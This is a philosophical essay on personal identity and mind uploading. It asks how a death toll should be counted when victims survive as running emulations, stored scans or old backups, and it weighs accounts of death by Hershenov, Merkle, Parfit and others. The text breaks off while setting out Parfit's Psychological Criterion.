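# Counting the dead when minds are preserved: personal identity, copies and the ethics of catastrophe

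## The question, and two catastrophes to count

Personal identity is the branch of philosophy that asks, among other things, what it takes for a person to continue existing over time. We don't normally need an answer to count the dead. After an earthquake, officials count the bodies and the missing, and this works because no part of a person's mind has so far outlasted their brain. For several decades, philosophers have asked what would follow if a machine could record a brain in enough detail that someone could later run the record and restore the mind.

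Suppose that such recording has become common and that a catastrophe then destroys nearly everyone's body. Records of many victims remain, and some are running on computers. One newspaper reports that almost everyone died, while another counts only those who left no record as dead. The editors agree about which bodies failed and what each computer holds, so searching the ruins further won't settle their dispute. They disagree about what it is for a person to die, and perhaps also about what a death toll should tell us. Forecasters of AI takeover have argued over the same point. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, imagines digitised humans in an alien zoo debating whether "everyone died" was technically true.

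### What could remain of a person

An emulation is a running digital copy of a particular person's brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for a model that produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation, and gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. That model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. So letters, videos and chatbots that talk like the deceased don't make the death toll hard to state.

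An archive is a stored record of a brain, physical or digital, that is not running but is detailed enough in principle to restore the mind. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of adult fruit-fly brains, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, as of 2025 no method could record every spike of nearly every neuron in the whole brain of any animal, and nobody knew which biological details a faithful emulation would need. In the method they describe, researchers record activity in the living brain and, after death, fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each one. Restoring a mind from a scan made only at the moment of death would require inferring the brain's function from its structure alone, which remains an unsolved problem. The invented cases below assume that this can be done.

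A backup is an archive made while the person was still alive, so it lacks whatever came afterwards. Backing up a human would require a scanner that leaves the brain intact, and Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, saw no technology on the horizon that could do this in enough detail. Backing up an AI would be much easier. The essay *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* imagines a conscious AI person, Shriya, who is destroyed in a parachuting accident and restored from a five-month-old backup. To her it feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. Other people have to tell her what happened in between, and she has to retake her knitting course.

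Is the one who wakes up Shriya, or somebody exactly like her? English uses "the same" for both, so philosophers distinguish numerical identity (being one and the same thing) from qualitative identity (being exactly alike). Parfit explains the difference with billiard balls in *The Unimportance of Identity*. Two white balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If one is painted red, it is no longer exactly like its earlier self, but it is still the same ball. Similarly, someone who says that a woman is "no longer the same person" after a bad accident means that her character has changed, not that the accident killed her.

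A perfect copy presents the opposite case, because it is exactly like the original but may not be the same person. Chalmers asks the reader to imagine a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. Exact likeness is therefore not enough to make a copy the same person as the original. This leaves open whether an emulation of Chalmers would be him, because an emulation, unlike the twin, would come from a scan of his brain, and that may matter.

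### A city and a server

The first invented catastrophe, the city case, happens to a city of 1,000,000 people.

| Group | Number of people | What remains of each |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | The living body |
| B | 99,000 | A scan made at death, now running as one emulation |
| C | 500,000 | A scan made at death, archived and not running |
| D | 200,000 | A backup ten years old, not running |
| E | 200,000 | Nothing |

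Counting bodies puts the toll at 999,000, while counting only the people of whom nothing is left puts it at 200,000. The 799,000 people in between fall into groups that theories of death and survival treat differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) says that people die when their lives end, but that it is less clear what the ending of a life consists in. This uncertainty hardly matters when counting bodies after an earthquake, but it matters a great deal when deciding how to count half a million archives on a shelf.

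The groups also roughly match distinctions Chalmers draws within uploading, his term for the migration of a mind from brain to computer. Group B went through destructive uploading, so their original brains are gone and their emulations are running. Group C is partway through delayed uploading. Their scans have been made but not yet activated, and may never be. Group D had nondestructive scans, and each person then lived another ten years.

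The second catastrophe, the server case, seems to involve far fewer people. A hundred people each run in 10,000 copies, which makes a million emulations. An accident destroys all but one copy of each person. The number of emulations destroyed, 999,900, is almost the same as the number of bodies lost in the city, but all hundred people still have a copy running.

The case comes in two versions. In the first, the copies of each person are still in identical states when the accident happens. They started from the same scan, have received the same inputs, and are thinking the same thoughts at the same moment. In the second, the copies have lived apart for a year, and each has its own friends and work and a year of memories that no other copy shares.

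How many people were on the server before the accident? Philosophers distinguish between a type, which is a pattern that can have many instances, and a token, which is one of those instances. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, introduces the distinction with a note to his daughter that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if we count types and four if we count tokens, and both answers are correct. The terms come from C. S. Peirce, who observed in 1906 that a printed page has about twenty instances of "the" on it, although English has only one such word. By the same reasoning, the server held a hundred types and a million tokens.

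The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to say which of the two numbers is the number of people. With words we can accept both answers, because the choice matters little. "Person" may be different, and ordinary usage is no guide, since every human mind so far has had exactly one instance and nobody has had to decide what the word counts. The year apart makes the question harder, because the copies of one person are then no longer exactly alike. Liebesman would count three Honda Civics as one model of car, and a few scratches on one of them wouldn't change that. It is less clear how much a copy can change before it stops being an instance of the same pattern.

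Researchers who study digital minds have encountered this problem and left it open. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) is a survey of expert forecasts about computer systems with subjective experience. Its designers considered telling participants how to count such minds but struggled to find a suitable criterion. They went ahead without one because they judged that it would make little difference to most of the answers, which is reasonable for a forecasting survey. In the server case, however, the choice of criterion determines whether the count is a hundred or a million.

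The two catastrophes are hard to count for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* uses the analogy of a story on a stage to distinguish two questions. The persistence question is which characters from the beginning have survived to the end, and the population question is how many are on the stage at any one time. The city case is mainly about persistence. We know that a million people lived there on the morning of the disaster, and we want to know which of them still exist in the evening. The server case raises the population question, because it is unclear how many people there are even before anything goes wrong.

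Both cases assume that an emulation is conscious. Chalmers thinks a good enough emulation probably would be, but biological theorists of consciousness hold that no nonbiological system can have experiences. If they are right, arguably nobody was ever on the server. The assumption separates that dispute from the one about identity, which would remain even if everyone agreed that emulations feel and think.

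### Three questions inside one

People use the answer to "How many died?" for at least three purposes: to say how many persons ceased to exist, to convey how much was lost and by whom, and to judge how much worse the world is for what happened. One number doesn't serve all three, even for ordinary disasters that involve no copies. It would if ceasing to exist were all that mattered, and mattered equally for everybody. We naturally assume that it is what matters, as Parfit remarks about our own futures.

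Suppose a fire in a care home kills forty residents, all aged 88, and an avalanche kills forty students, all aged 20. Forty persons cease to exist in each catastrophe. One common public-health measure, years of potential life lost, subtracts each victim's age from a reference age, often 75, and counts zero for anyone older. With a reference age of 75, the total is 2,200 years for the avalanche and zero for the fire. The zero results from the choice of reference age, since people aged 88 still have something to lose. If each resident would otherwise have lived another four years, the residents lost 160 years in total, still less than a tenth of the students' loss.

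Broome, in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, gives the reasoning behind such sums. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because the dead do not exist, so there is no time at which it harms them. Broome accepts that there is no such time but rejects the conclusion. Cutting the last chapter of a book can make it six thousand words shorter without removing a word from the remaining pages. Similarly, to measure what someone loses by dying, we compare their whole life with the longer one they would otherwise have had. The difference is the rest of that life, which a toll of forty does not count.

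Even people who agree on how many died, and at what ages, may disagree about the size of the loss. If a death is worse the more years of life it takes, the earliest death is the worst. Greaves (2015), in *‘Overlapping consensus’ on deaths early in life*, contrasts this with the intuition that the worst deaths are those between the ages of about 15 and 30. McMahan, in *Foreword*, recounts how the Global Burden of Disease Study, which measures how much diseases harm people around the world, at first weighted years by age and discounted later ones, so that an adolescent's death could count as a greater misfortune than a newborn's. The researchers later dropped both adjustments. The death of a baby just after birth then counted as a substantially greater loss than the death of a 20-year-old, while the death of a fetus just before birth counted as no loss. McMahan finds it hard to believe that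 a few minutes could make such a difference, at least if the fetus and the baby are the same individual.

How much worse the world is may be yet another question. Some of the students would have had children who will now never exist. Those children are not victims, since someone who never exists cannot suffer from it. Broome concludes that when a couple decides against having a child, the decision harms no child, but the world may still be worse for it, or better, or equally good. Whether a missing person makes an outcome worse is a question in population axiology. *Population axiology* (Greaves 2017) defines the field as the study of when one state of affairs is better than another if the two may differ in how many people ever live and in who they are. The rival theories differ on this, and all of them face serious objections.

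This loss is separate from what the victims themselves lose. If the avalanche instead struck an isolated island where the forty students were the only people young enough to have children, the same number would die, and each would lose what they would have lost on the mainland, but the island would have no next generation. Official valuations of life seldom include such effects. Greaves (2015), in *The social disvalue of premature deaths*, points out that the dominant methods value a premature death by what the person who dies loses and ignore its effects on everybody else.

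The three questions can be answered more independently of each other in the city and server cases, because copies allow combinations of answers that ordinary disasters don't. Someone might say that the half million people with archives have died, but that most of the harm would be undone if somebody ran the archives next year. Someone else might say that they are all still alive, but that they lose something every year their archives aren't run. In the server case, one could hold that no person ceased to exist, since each of the hundred still has a copy running, and still think the accident a disaster because 999,900 streams of experience have stopped. And if the copies had lived apart for a year, the destruction of each one also destroyed memories that existed nowhere else, whether or not the copy was a person in its own right.

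## Whether a person whose mind is only stored is dead

Half of the city's people are in group C and left only scans that nobody has run. An American coroner would probably pronounce them all dead. *Cryonics, Survival, and the Irreversibility of Death*, by Buben and Stokes on the Blog of the APA, quotes the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law meant to give US states one definition of death. Under the Act, a person is dead once either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem, have irreversibly stopped.

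Most of the difficulty lies in the word "irreversible". Buben and Stokes describe the case of Benjamin Schreiber, an Iowa prisoner serving a life sentence, whom doctors had to resuscitate in 2015. Four years later he asked a court to release him, arguing that he had died and so had served his sentence. The court refused because he was clearly not dead. Whatever had stopped in 2015 had not stopped irreversibly, since doctors had restarted it.

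A stop is irreversible if it cannot be undone, and permanent if it will not be undone, whether or not it could be. Suppose a patient has asked not to be resuscitated, and her heart stops in a well-equipped hospital. For the first few minutes the doctors could restart it, but they respect her wishes. Merkle points out in *Information-Theoretic Death* that a doctor may already pronounce her dead during those minutes, when her condition is permanent but not irreversible. An archive could be in the same position if it was good enough to restore someone but sat unused in a vault until a fire destroyed it.

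### What "cannot" ranges over

Whether a mind that has stopped can be restarted depends on who is trying and what tools they have. Zeleznikow-Johnston's *What Is Death?*, an excerpt from the book *The Future Loves You*, describes a woman whose heart stops while she is sitting at home. She loses consciousness after about fifteen seconds. After about ninety seconds, her neurons have run out of energy and can no longer conduct signals. After somewhere between five and twenty minutes, present medicine can no longer bring her back to consciousness.

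Nothing definite happens to the structure of her brain at that point. Her synapses, the connections between neurons that probably hold most of her memories, remain identifiable under a microscope for at least four hours and often for most of a day, although molecular damage may begin sooner. A century ago a doctor would have called her dead when her heart stopped, and the point at which doctors declare death may move again if medicine improves.

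So "cannot be reversed" has at least three readings. It may mean that the medicine available at the time cannot reverse her condition, in which case she is dead within minutes. It may also mean that no technology people ever develop will be able to reverse it, or that the laws of nature rule out reversing it. The choice matters a great deal for group C, because present medicine cannot reverse their condition, but the laws of nature may allow better technology to do so.

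### Hershenov's case against irreversibility

In *The Problematic Role of “Irreversibility” in the Definition of Death*, Hershenov (2003) argues that no reading of “irreversibility” gives an acceptable account of death. His argument applies equally to definitions based on the heart and lungs, the whole brain, or the parts of the brain that support consciousness. The argument has five steps.

1. If death is the irreversible loss of some vital function, then whether a person is dead depends on which means of reversing the loss we count.
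2. Suppose we count the means available on the spot. Of two people in the same physical condition, one may then be dead in a poor hospital and the other alive in an advanced clinic. Counting whatever exists anywhere in the world only moves the problem, because a patient today could be alive in a condition in which a patient a century ago was dead.
3. Suppose instead that we count everything the laws of nature allow. In a future where hospitals routinely freeze people whose hearts have stopped, millions or even billions might spend centuries not dead. If biology turned out to make their revival impossible, they would have been dead all along, and no coroner could have known.
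4. Death is a biological change in the organism itself, so it cannot depend on what doctors elsewhere, or in the future, are able to do.
5. The definition of death should therefore not mention irreversibility.

To support the fourth step, Hershenov imagines frozen patients on their way to a clinic that can revive them. During the journey, the last technicians who know the procedure die. If death depended on existing technology, the patients would die on the way, although nothing inside them had changed.

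This seems to me a good objection to any definition tied to the medicine of a particular time or place. It has less force against a definition based on the laws of nature, which are the same everywhere and at all times, so two brains in the same state would always be classified the same way. The remaining objection is that billions of frozen people would not be dead, or would be dead without anyone knowing. Our ignorance alone is a weak objection, since a sailor missing at sea is either alive or dead whether or not we can find out. It is harder to say whether calling the frozen people "not dead" is absurd. Hershenov finds it very strange, but advocates of cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later, believe that such people are not dead.

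Replacing "cannot be reversed" with "will not be reversed" doesn't satisfy Hershenov either. Buben and Stokes explain one problem with the change. If the future is already fixed, each frozen person is now either alive or dead, and we have to wait to learn which. If the future is open, they are neither for now. Hershenov adds that, under this definition, a revival in the next century would have to cause somebody to be alive in this one. He accepts that later events can make an earlier battle the beginning of a world war, but says they cannot settle whether the battle took place.

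A defender of permanence could reply that whether an event ends a life can depend on what happens later, just as whether an event begins a war can. A revival would turn an apparent ending into an interruption without retroactively changing anything in the freezer. Hershenov himself thinks that a dead organism can go on existing for a while, so its existence needn't depend on a later revival.

His own proposal comes from a 1975 paper by Lawrence Becker. A wave sweeps a sailor overboard and holds him under until his heart and lungs stop. The current then throws him onto the shore, where he starts breathing again without help. We would not say that he had died. On Becker's criterion, an organism is dead when its vital functions have stopped and it cannot restart them by itself. Frozen people are therefore dead, as most people would expect, and a coroner can establish this by examining the body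 alone.

On this view, paramedics bring thousands of people back from the dead every day, some of them more than once. Hershenov accepts this consequence, but says few others have. Karen Gervais called the idea of reversing death inconsistent, and Green and Wikler also rejected it, though they sympathised with the rest of Becker's account of biological death.

Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest is a difficult case for Hershenov's criterion. Surgeons cool a patient and stop the circulation, and the brain's electrical activity ceases for a time. *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) reports that this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. The patient cannot restart without the surgical team, so on that criterion she dies on the operating table and the team resurrects her, a description I doubt many surgeons would accept.

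"Dead" may have two senses, one for an organism that cannot restart itself and one for an organism that nothing could restart. Hershenov considers this and recommends dropping the sense that depends on outside help, partly because doctors cannot tell from bedside tests whether a brain stem is destroyed or is intact but not working. That is a sensible reason for doctors, but it has less weight in the city, where anyone can look up whether a resident left a scan.

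Buben and Stokes see another practical advantage in Hershenov's view. Revival after decades is so unlikely that law and medicine could ignore it until it happens, and meanwhile everybody would remain either alive or dead.

In *Potentiality, Possibility, and the Irreversibility of Death*, Eberl (2008) reaches a similar conclusion from Aristotle and Aquinas. For Aristotle, a soul is the form of a natural body that has life potentially in it. Eberl concludes that a cryopreserved corpse does not have life potentially in it in the required sense, so the soul has already left. If doctors did revive the corpse, the soul would literally have reanimated it, which he describes as a kind of technologically induced resurrection. Death would then be reversible in a limited sense. A scan on a disk is not a body, so it presumably has an even weaker claim to potential life.

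That difference between a frozen body and a scan also matters for Hershenov. Some philosophers, among them Peter van Inwagen and Eric Olson, hold that an organism that has ceased to exist cannot come back, because anything reassembled from its atoms would be a duplicate. Hershenov replies that dying and ceasing to exist may be separate events. A dead car engine is still an engine, and a mechanic can repair it. The reply works for a frozen body, which still exists and can be thawed, but not for a city resident with only a digital scan, who has no body left to revive. On Hershenov's criterion, everyone in group C died in the catastrophe. Whether anybody could bring them back depends on whether a mind restored from a scan would be the same person.

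Hershenov argues that surgeons should not take organs from the dead if this would prevent a revival that is technically feasible or likely to become so soon. He adds that the wishes of someone willing to pay for their own freezing should generally protect them too. By the same reasoning, erasing group C's archives could wrong the people stored in them, even if those people are dead.

### Death as the loss of information

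Merkle keeps the requirement that death be irreversible and applies it in its strictest form. On his information-theoretic criterion, a person is dead when the structures that encode memory and personality are so badly disrupted that nobody could recover them even in principle. He compares the brain to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. The computer stops working, but the data on its disk survives, and with enough effort an engineer could repair the machine with its contents intact. Burning the disk and stirring the ashes would make the contents unrecoverable. Merkle notes that people destroy classified documents this way, and that cremation does the same to bodies.

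When he published the criterion in 1992, he located the information in the structures of the brain. His current version leaves out the brain, and a person is not dead if someone could in principle infer the state of their memory and personality and restore it. The change matters in the city because only the scans of the residents' brains remain. Under the current version, nobody in group C is dead, provided the scans are good enough. Everyone in group E is dead, and group D raises the question of how much a person can lose and still count as recovered.

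Merkle uses "in principle" to mean within the limits that physics places on any technology, and he admits that a change in physical theory might change who counts as dead. Certain kinds of time travel, for example, would allow someone to reverse even information-theoretic death. Hershenov raises a less exotic possibility, a future machine that finds and reassembles the atoms of people who were cremated. He thinks such a machine would surely not show that they had never died. Merkle could answer that no such machine is physically possible, but then our confidence that the cremated are dead would rest on a claim about physics.

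Zeleznikow-Johnston shares the worry that present definitions of death depend too much on equipment. Calling someone dead because the right machine is missing is like calling good food spoiled because there is no refrigerator nearby. But *What Is Death?* proposes the opposite remedy to Hershenov's. It defines death by damage that no technology could ever repair, so that whether someone is dead does not depend on the equipment available locally.

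Some of the disagreement may come from using the word "death" for different purposes. Merkle treats death as the point at which our obligation to look after a patient ends, while Hershenov treats it as a biological event and states the obligations separately. Both would tell the custodian of group C's archives to keep the power on, but they would disagree about whether switching it off would kill anyone.

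Thomas Donaldson took a version of this disagreement to court. In 1988, doctors diagnosed a brain tumour and predicted that he would die by 1993. Donaldson wanted cryonic preservation before the tumour destroyed much more of his brain, so doctors would have to hasten his death. Andrade and Redondo (2023), in *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect*, recount that the doctors asked for protection from prosecution, because hastening his death would normally be murder. The Californian courts refused, and his appeal failed.

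Andrade and Redondo argue that, if the information-theoretic criterion is right, Donaldson was not asking for euthanasia. He was trying to save the information that made him who he was, which the tumour was going to destroy. They acknowledge that mainly cryonics enthusiasts defend the criterion, but argue that it fits well with the common philosophical view that psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time.

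Donaldson lived until 2006, thirteen years longer than his doctors had predicted. If the court had granted his request, he would have given up those years for storage and an unknown chance of revival. Even if he had not been dead while stored, he would not have been living his life, which is easy to overlook when the argument is only about whether stored people are dead.

Some cryonicists have proposed a separate category for this condition. The essay *The Third State* traces the term to a 1983 article by Mike Darwin, and its author took it up again in 1991. On this proposal, people in storage are not alive, because they have no metabolism, and not dead, because what remains of them still encodes their identity. The essay compares them to a computer that is switched off but not destroyed. It explicitly includes people who exist only as digital information, so group C would qualify.

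The proposal describes an archive better than either "alive" or "dead" does, and a newspaper could use it to add a column. But it still requires a test, because an archive belongs in the new column only if it preserves enough. If it turns out not to, the person was dead from the start. Hershenov also points out that calling frozen people neither alive nor dead doesn't answer one of his original complaints, since there would still be millions of people born centuries ago who had not died.

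### An archive erased after fifty years

Suppose a woman in group C has an archive good enough to restore her. Nobody ever restores her, and fifty years after the catastrophe a technician erases the archive. The accounts give different dates for her death and different death tolls for her group on the evening of the catastrophe.

| Account of death | When she dies | Group C's dead on that evening |
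|---|---|---|
| Present medicine cannot reverse it | The day of the catastrophe | 500,000 |
| Nobody will ever reverse it | The day of the catastrophe | Unknown until someone restores or loses each archive |
| The organism cannot restart itself (Hershenov) | The day of the catastrophe | 500,000 |
| The body no longer has life potentially in it (Eberl) | The day of the catastrophe | 500,000 |
| Nobody could recover the information (Merkle) | Year fifty | 0 |
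| Third state | Year fifty, though she stopped living on the day of the catastrophe | 0, with 500,000 in storage |

The answer in the first row can change even if nobody touches the disk. If engineers learn in year thirty to restore archives, present medicine can then help her, so she stops being dead. When the technician erases the disk twenty years later, she dies, apparently for the second time. This is Hershenov's objection again, and I don't see a good answer to it.

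On Merkle's criterion, the technician's mistake kills a woman who has had no experiences for fifty years. Whether her death counts toward the catastrophe's toll then depends on what caused it. Statisticians already face this question with road deaths, and many countries count a crash victim only if the victim dies within thirty days. It seems wrong to blame the catastrophe if the technician pressed the wrong key, but it would be more natural to add her to the toll if the catastrophe had started a slow corrosion that ruined the disk after fifty years. In either case, the newspaper's original figure was correct when it was printed.

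The toll really rises in retrospect only on the permanence view. On that view, the woman was dead from the first evening because nobody was ever going to restore her, and a newspaper that left her out of the toll made a mistake that nobody could have discovered for fifty years. Permanence is therefore a poor basis for a death toll.

What happened later may still be a good guide to how much the woman lost, if we measure the loss as Broome does, by the life she would otherwise have had. If engineers had restored her after ten years, she might still have had much of her life ahead of her. The erasure ended that possibility, so it affects how much she lost through the catastrophe and its aftermath, even if it cannot change whether she was dead on the first evening.

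Hershenov's count, by contrast, never needs revising. If someone restored the entire group the next morning, half a million people would still have died and, if they really are the same people, half a million would have come back. But it also counts a resident with a perfect scan the same as one who left only ash, and most of us would care which of the two we were.

### What specialists think a preserved brain retains

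So far I have assumed that the scans hold enough to restore a mind. Researchers have asked two groups of specialists how likely a preserved brain is to hold that much. Their questions are similar to the problem of group C, but not identical.

The first survey, *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), received responses from 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Thirty-three had published on the physical traces of memory, and 279 had been listed in the abstracts of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The questions were about a brain successfully preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, in which chemicals fix the tissue before it is cooled to a glassy solid.

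The median respondent gave a 41% chance that such a brain would retain enough information to decode, in theory, at least some long-term memories. The answers clustered near 10% and near 75%, so the median doesn't describe either group very well.

Another question, closer to the case of group C, was about scientists who had a detailed structural map of one animal's brain but recordings of activity only from other members of its species. The median estimate of the probability that the scientists could in theory build an emulation that reproduced the original animal's long-term memory behaviour was 40%. With recordings from the animal itself as well, the median rose to 62%. The city's scans were made at death, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

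Only 12.1% of the memory researchers and 7.3% of the conference group responded, but the invitation did not mention preservation, which should have reduced self-selection by people who already favoured it. The memory researchers' median estimate for decoding was 30%, against 50% for the conference group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Respondents also disagreed about which physical details hold a memory, though 70.5% agreed that connections between neurons and their strengths matter most.

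The same three researchers then surveyed 334 US physicians in October 2025, through an online platform that paid participants (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026, *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*). They asked the physicians to imagine an elderly patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with scans and biopsies showing an intact brain down to the synapses and the distribution of key molecules. They then asked how probable it was that the brain still held a significant amount of the information needed for memory and personality, so that reviving the patient might be technologically possible, even in the distant future.

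The median answer was 25.5%, and medians by specialty ranged from about 20% to 30%. On a separate question, 27.9% found it plausible that preservation could allow some form of revival, while 47.0% found it implausible. Doctors who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates, perhaps because knowledge increases confidence, or because people who already hope for life extension read more about it.

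The physicians were estimating whether enough information remains for revival to be possible, not whether revival will happen, although the paper's discussion once calls the figure an estimate of "revival success". Gizmodo noted that all three authors work in cryonics or brain preservation. This does not invalidate the responses, but it is a reason to rely on the wording of the question more than on the paper's summary of it. The responses are opinions about something that nobody has tested in a human.

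Both surveys came before several results in 2026. *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (2026) reports that the adult mouse hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, regained near-normal electrical function after researchers cooled it into a glass-like solid and rewarmed it. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* (2026) found similar activity in preserved and unpreserved organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory.

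The same approach has partly worked in a larger organ. Phelan (2026), in *Scientists Just Revived Pig Kidneys Frozen for a Year*, reports that researchers at the University of Minnesota cooled pig kidneys to −150 °C with minimal damage to their vital functions. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, states that the kidneys produced urine after being rewarmed and transplanted. The work had not yet undergone peer review, and the team had not shown that the kidneys could keep an animal alive in the long term.

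These experiments aim to restart living tissue. Group C left scans, so their prospects depend more on whether a brain's structure contains the information needed to rebuild the mind. Infobae's *Un procedimiento experimental logra conservar la estructura cerebral* (2026) describes more relevant work by the company Nectome. Nectome's researchers chemically fixed pig brains and could still identify the cells and connections afterwards, but they did not revive a brain or read a memory from one.

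*Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026) describes an experiment by one of its own authors in which nematode worms retained learned behaviours after cryopreservation. Nobody has independently replicated it, and each worm has about 300 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain. According to the paper, it is unresolved whether preserving structure alone would preserve memory, let alone identity. The 2026 results make it somewhat easier to believe that a brain can stop completely and start again, but I don't think they justify an estimate much higher than those in the surveys.

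### An expected toll for the city

If we set aside for now the assumption that group C's archives are good enough, we can use the physicians' estimate to calculate an expected death toll. We round the estimate to 25% and count archived people as dead unless restoring them is possible. We count groups A and B as survivors and groups D and E as dead. The expected number of deaths in group C is 75% of 500,000, or 375,000. Adding the 400,000 people in groups D and E gives an expected toll of 775,000.

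The result changes considerably with the estimate. At 40%, the neuroscientists' median for building an emulation, it falls to 700,000. Their answers to the easier question of decoding some memories had two peaks, which would give 850,000 and 525,000 if we applied them to restoring a whole person.

The actual toll can also differ from the expected one. The machines scanned everyone in group C in the same way, so their chances are closely linked. If the method captures what matters, nearly all the archives may be adequate, and if it misses something essential, probably none are. If we treat this as a single gamble, there is a 75% chance that 900,000 people are dead and a 25% chance that 400,000 are. The average is still 775,000, but that is not the toll in either case. McKenzie makes a related point in *How likely is brain preservation to work?*, which is that the probabilities of the separate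 steps needed for successful revival all depend heavily on whether the basic premise of preservation is sound.

The calculation also assumes the information-theoretic criterion, because it counts people as not dead if someone could restore them. On the permanence view, they count as not dead only if someone actually does restore them. If there were only an even chance that anyone would restore an adequate archive, each person's probability of not being dead would fall to 12.5% and the expected toll would rise to 837,500. On Hershenov's view, this probability does not affect the number of deaths in group C, because all 500,000 people died when their bodies stopped and could not restart themselves.

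Finally, the physicians' scenario was about as favourable as possible, with the patient's own brain preserved and examined. Group C left only scans, but the calculation treats the two as equally good. It also assumes that a person whose mind is revived has survived. If the revived mind would be somebody new, everyone in group C is dead, however good the archives are. The 99,000 people in group B, whose emulations are already running, would presumably be dead too, and the toll would return to 999,000.

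## Whether a running copy is the person who was copied

If copying a mind can save anyone, it has saved the 99,000 people in group B, because each has one emulation running and nobody else can claim to be the same person. Their relatives have to decide whether to hold funerals, even though on the evening of the catastrophe the emulations remember the morning, ask about their children and ask when they can go home.

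### If emulations feel nothing

If an emulation has no experiences, that would be one reason to hold a funeral for the person who was copied. Gäb (2023) explains in *Should You Upload Your Mind?* that the hope of surviving in a computer rests on two separate assumptions. One is that a person's identity depends on their psychology. The other is that mental states are computational, so they stay the same when the information moves to a new medium, just as "Roses are red" is the same sentence in ink, speech and Morse code.

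Someone who accepts the first assumption and rejects the second will see the emulations as machines that imitate the dead. If that is right, running them has saved nobody. The scans might still be worth keeping, because a future machine could use one to build a living brain, which even those who think that only biological systems are conscious would accept as conscious. Group B would then be in the same position as group C, with complete records that nobody has yet used to build living brains.

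Knight (2019) argues in *Killing Science Fiction* that every conscious state fixes its own history back to an earlier conscious state, so nobody can copy a conscious state by duplicating a brain, whether in silicon or in flesh. On his view, the death toll is 999,000, however good the records are.

Other writers appeal to the no-cloning theorem in quantum physics, which states that no procedure can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025) argues that a machine could therefore move a brain's quantum state elsewhere only by destroying the original state, so one person could never have two exact continuations. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) is more cautious about whether the theorem applies to minds, but concludes that if copying a bounded physical system is impossible in principle, the reason lies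 in quantum mechanics, as far as we know from current physics.

These arguments require more exactness than survival seems to need. The quantum state of a living brain changes constantly, and the person survives. The theorem would matter for group B only if consciousness or identity depended on quantum details that a scan misses, and nobody has shown that it does. We can therefore keep assuming that the emulations are conscious and ask whether they are the people who were scanned.

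### A trip to Mars

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a traveller who steps into a cubicle on Earth and presses a green button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of all his cells, then sends the record to Mars by radio. A replicator there builds an exactly similar brain and body out of new matter, and the man who wakes up still has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Parfit calls this teletransportation. Some readers of science fiction think it is just the fastest way to travel. Others think that the traveller dies when he presses the button, and that the man on Mars is somebody else.

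Group B made almost the same journey, but arrived in a computer instead of a new body. The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that such stories can teach us much, because our words have no fixed meaning in circumstances that nobody has had to describe. Parfit answers that the stories produce strong beliefs in most of us, and that these beliefs, like those of a man who refuses to press the green button, are about ourselves and not about words.

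### Bodies and brains

According to animalism, a person is a biological organism, and someone later is the same person if and only if they are the same living organism. Eric Olson, one of its main defenders, argues roughly as follows. There is a human animal in your chair, and it has a working brain, so presumably it thinks. If you were something other than that animal, two thinkers would be sitting there with the same thoughts, and you could not tell which one you were. It is simpler to suppose that you are the animal.

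The animals of group B are dead, so the people are dead. The emulations are newcomers with borrowed memories.

Animalism is harder to accept when we imagine a transplant. If surgeons moved your brain into another body, the patient who woke up would remember your life, but on the usual form of animalism that patient would not be you. Many people who think they are physical things would rather say they go where their brain goes. Parfit's version of this view, the Physical Criterion, has two conditions. Enough of the earlier person's brain must still exist, as the later person's brain, to be the brain of a living person, and nobody else may have enough of it too. The first condition explains why patients on heart-lung machines still exist. The second is needed because a surgeon might give half of the brain to each of two people.

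This criterion also puts all of group B among the dead. Parfit notes that some Christians have insisted on burial for a similar reason. They thought that if fire scattered their ashes, God could make only a replica of them. Other Christians believed that God could bring them back by reassembling the original matter, much as a watch that has been taken apart is the same watch once it is put back together. Even on this view, the emulations would not be the people who were copied, because they contain none of the original matter.

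### Memory and its causes

Locke suggested that memory makes someone the same person over time. His suggestion fails as it stands, because people forget things they did. For example, Parfit could not remember putting on his shirt one morning, though he was certainly the person who put it on.

Parfit repairs the view by counting other links besides memory, such as the link between an intention and the act that carries it out, or a belief or desire that persists. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if, over any day, there are at least half as many of these links as in the daily lives of nearly all actual people. Strong connections fade over the decades, but identity does not. If you are the person who went to bed last night, and that person is the one who went to bed the night before, and so on back to childhood, then you are the child. So Parfit appeals to overlapping chains of strong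 connectedness, which he calls psychological continuity.

On the Psychological Criterion, someone today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if three conditions hold:

1. The two are psychologically continuous.
2. The continuity has the right kind of cause.
3. No different person is also psychologically continuous with the past person.

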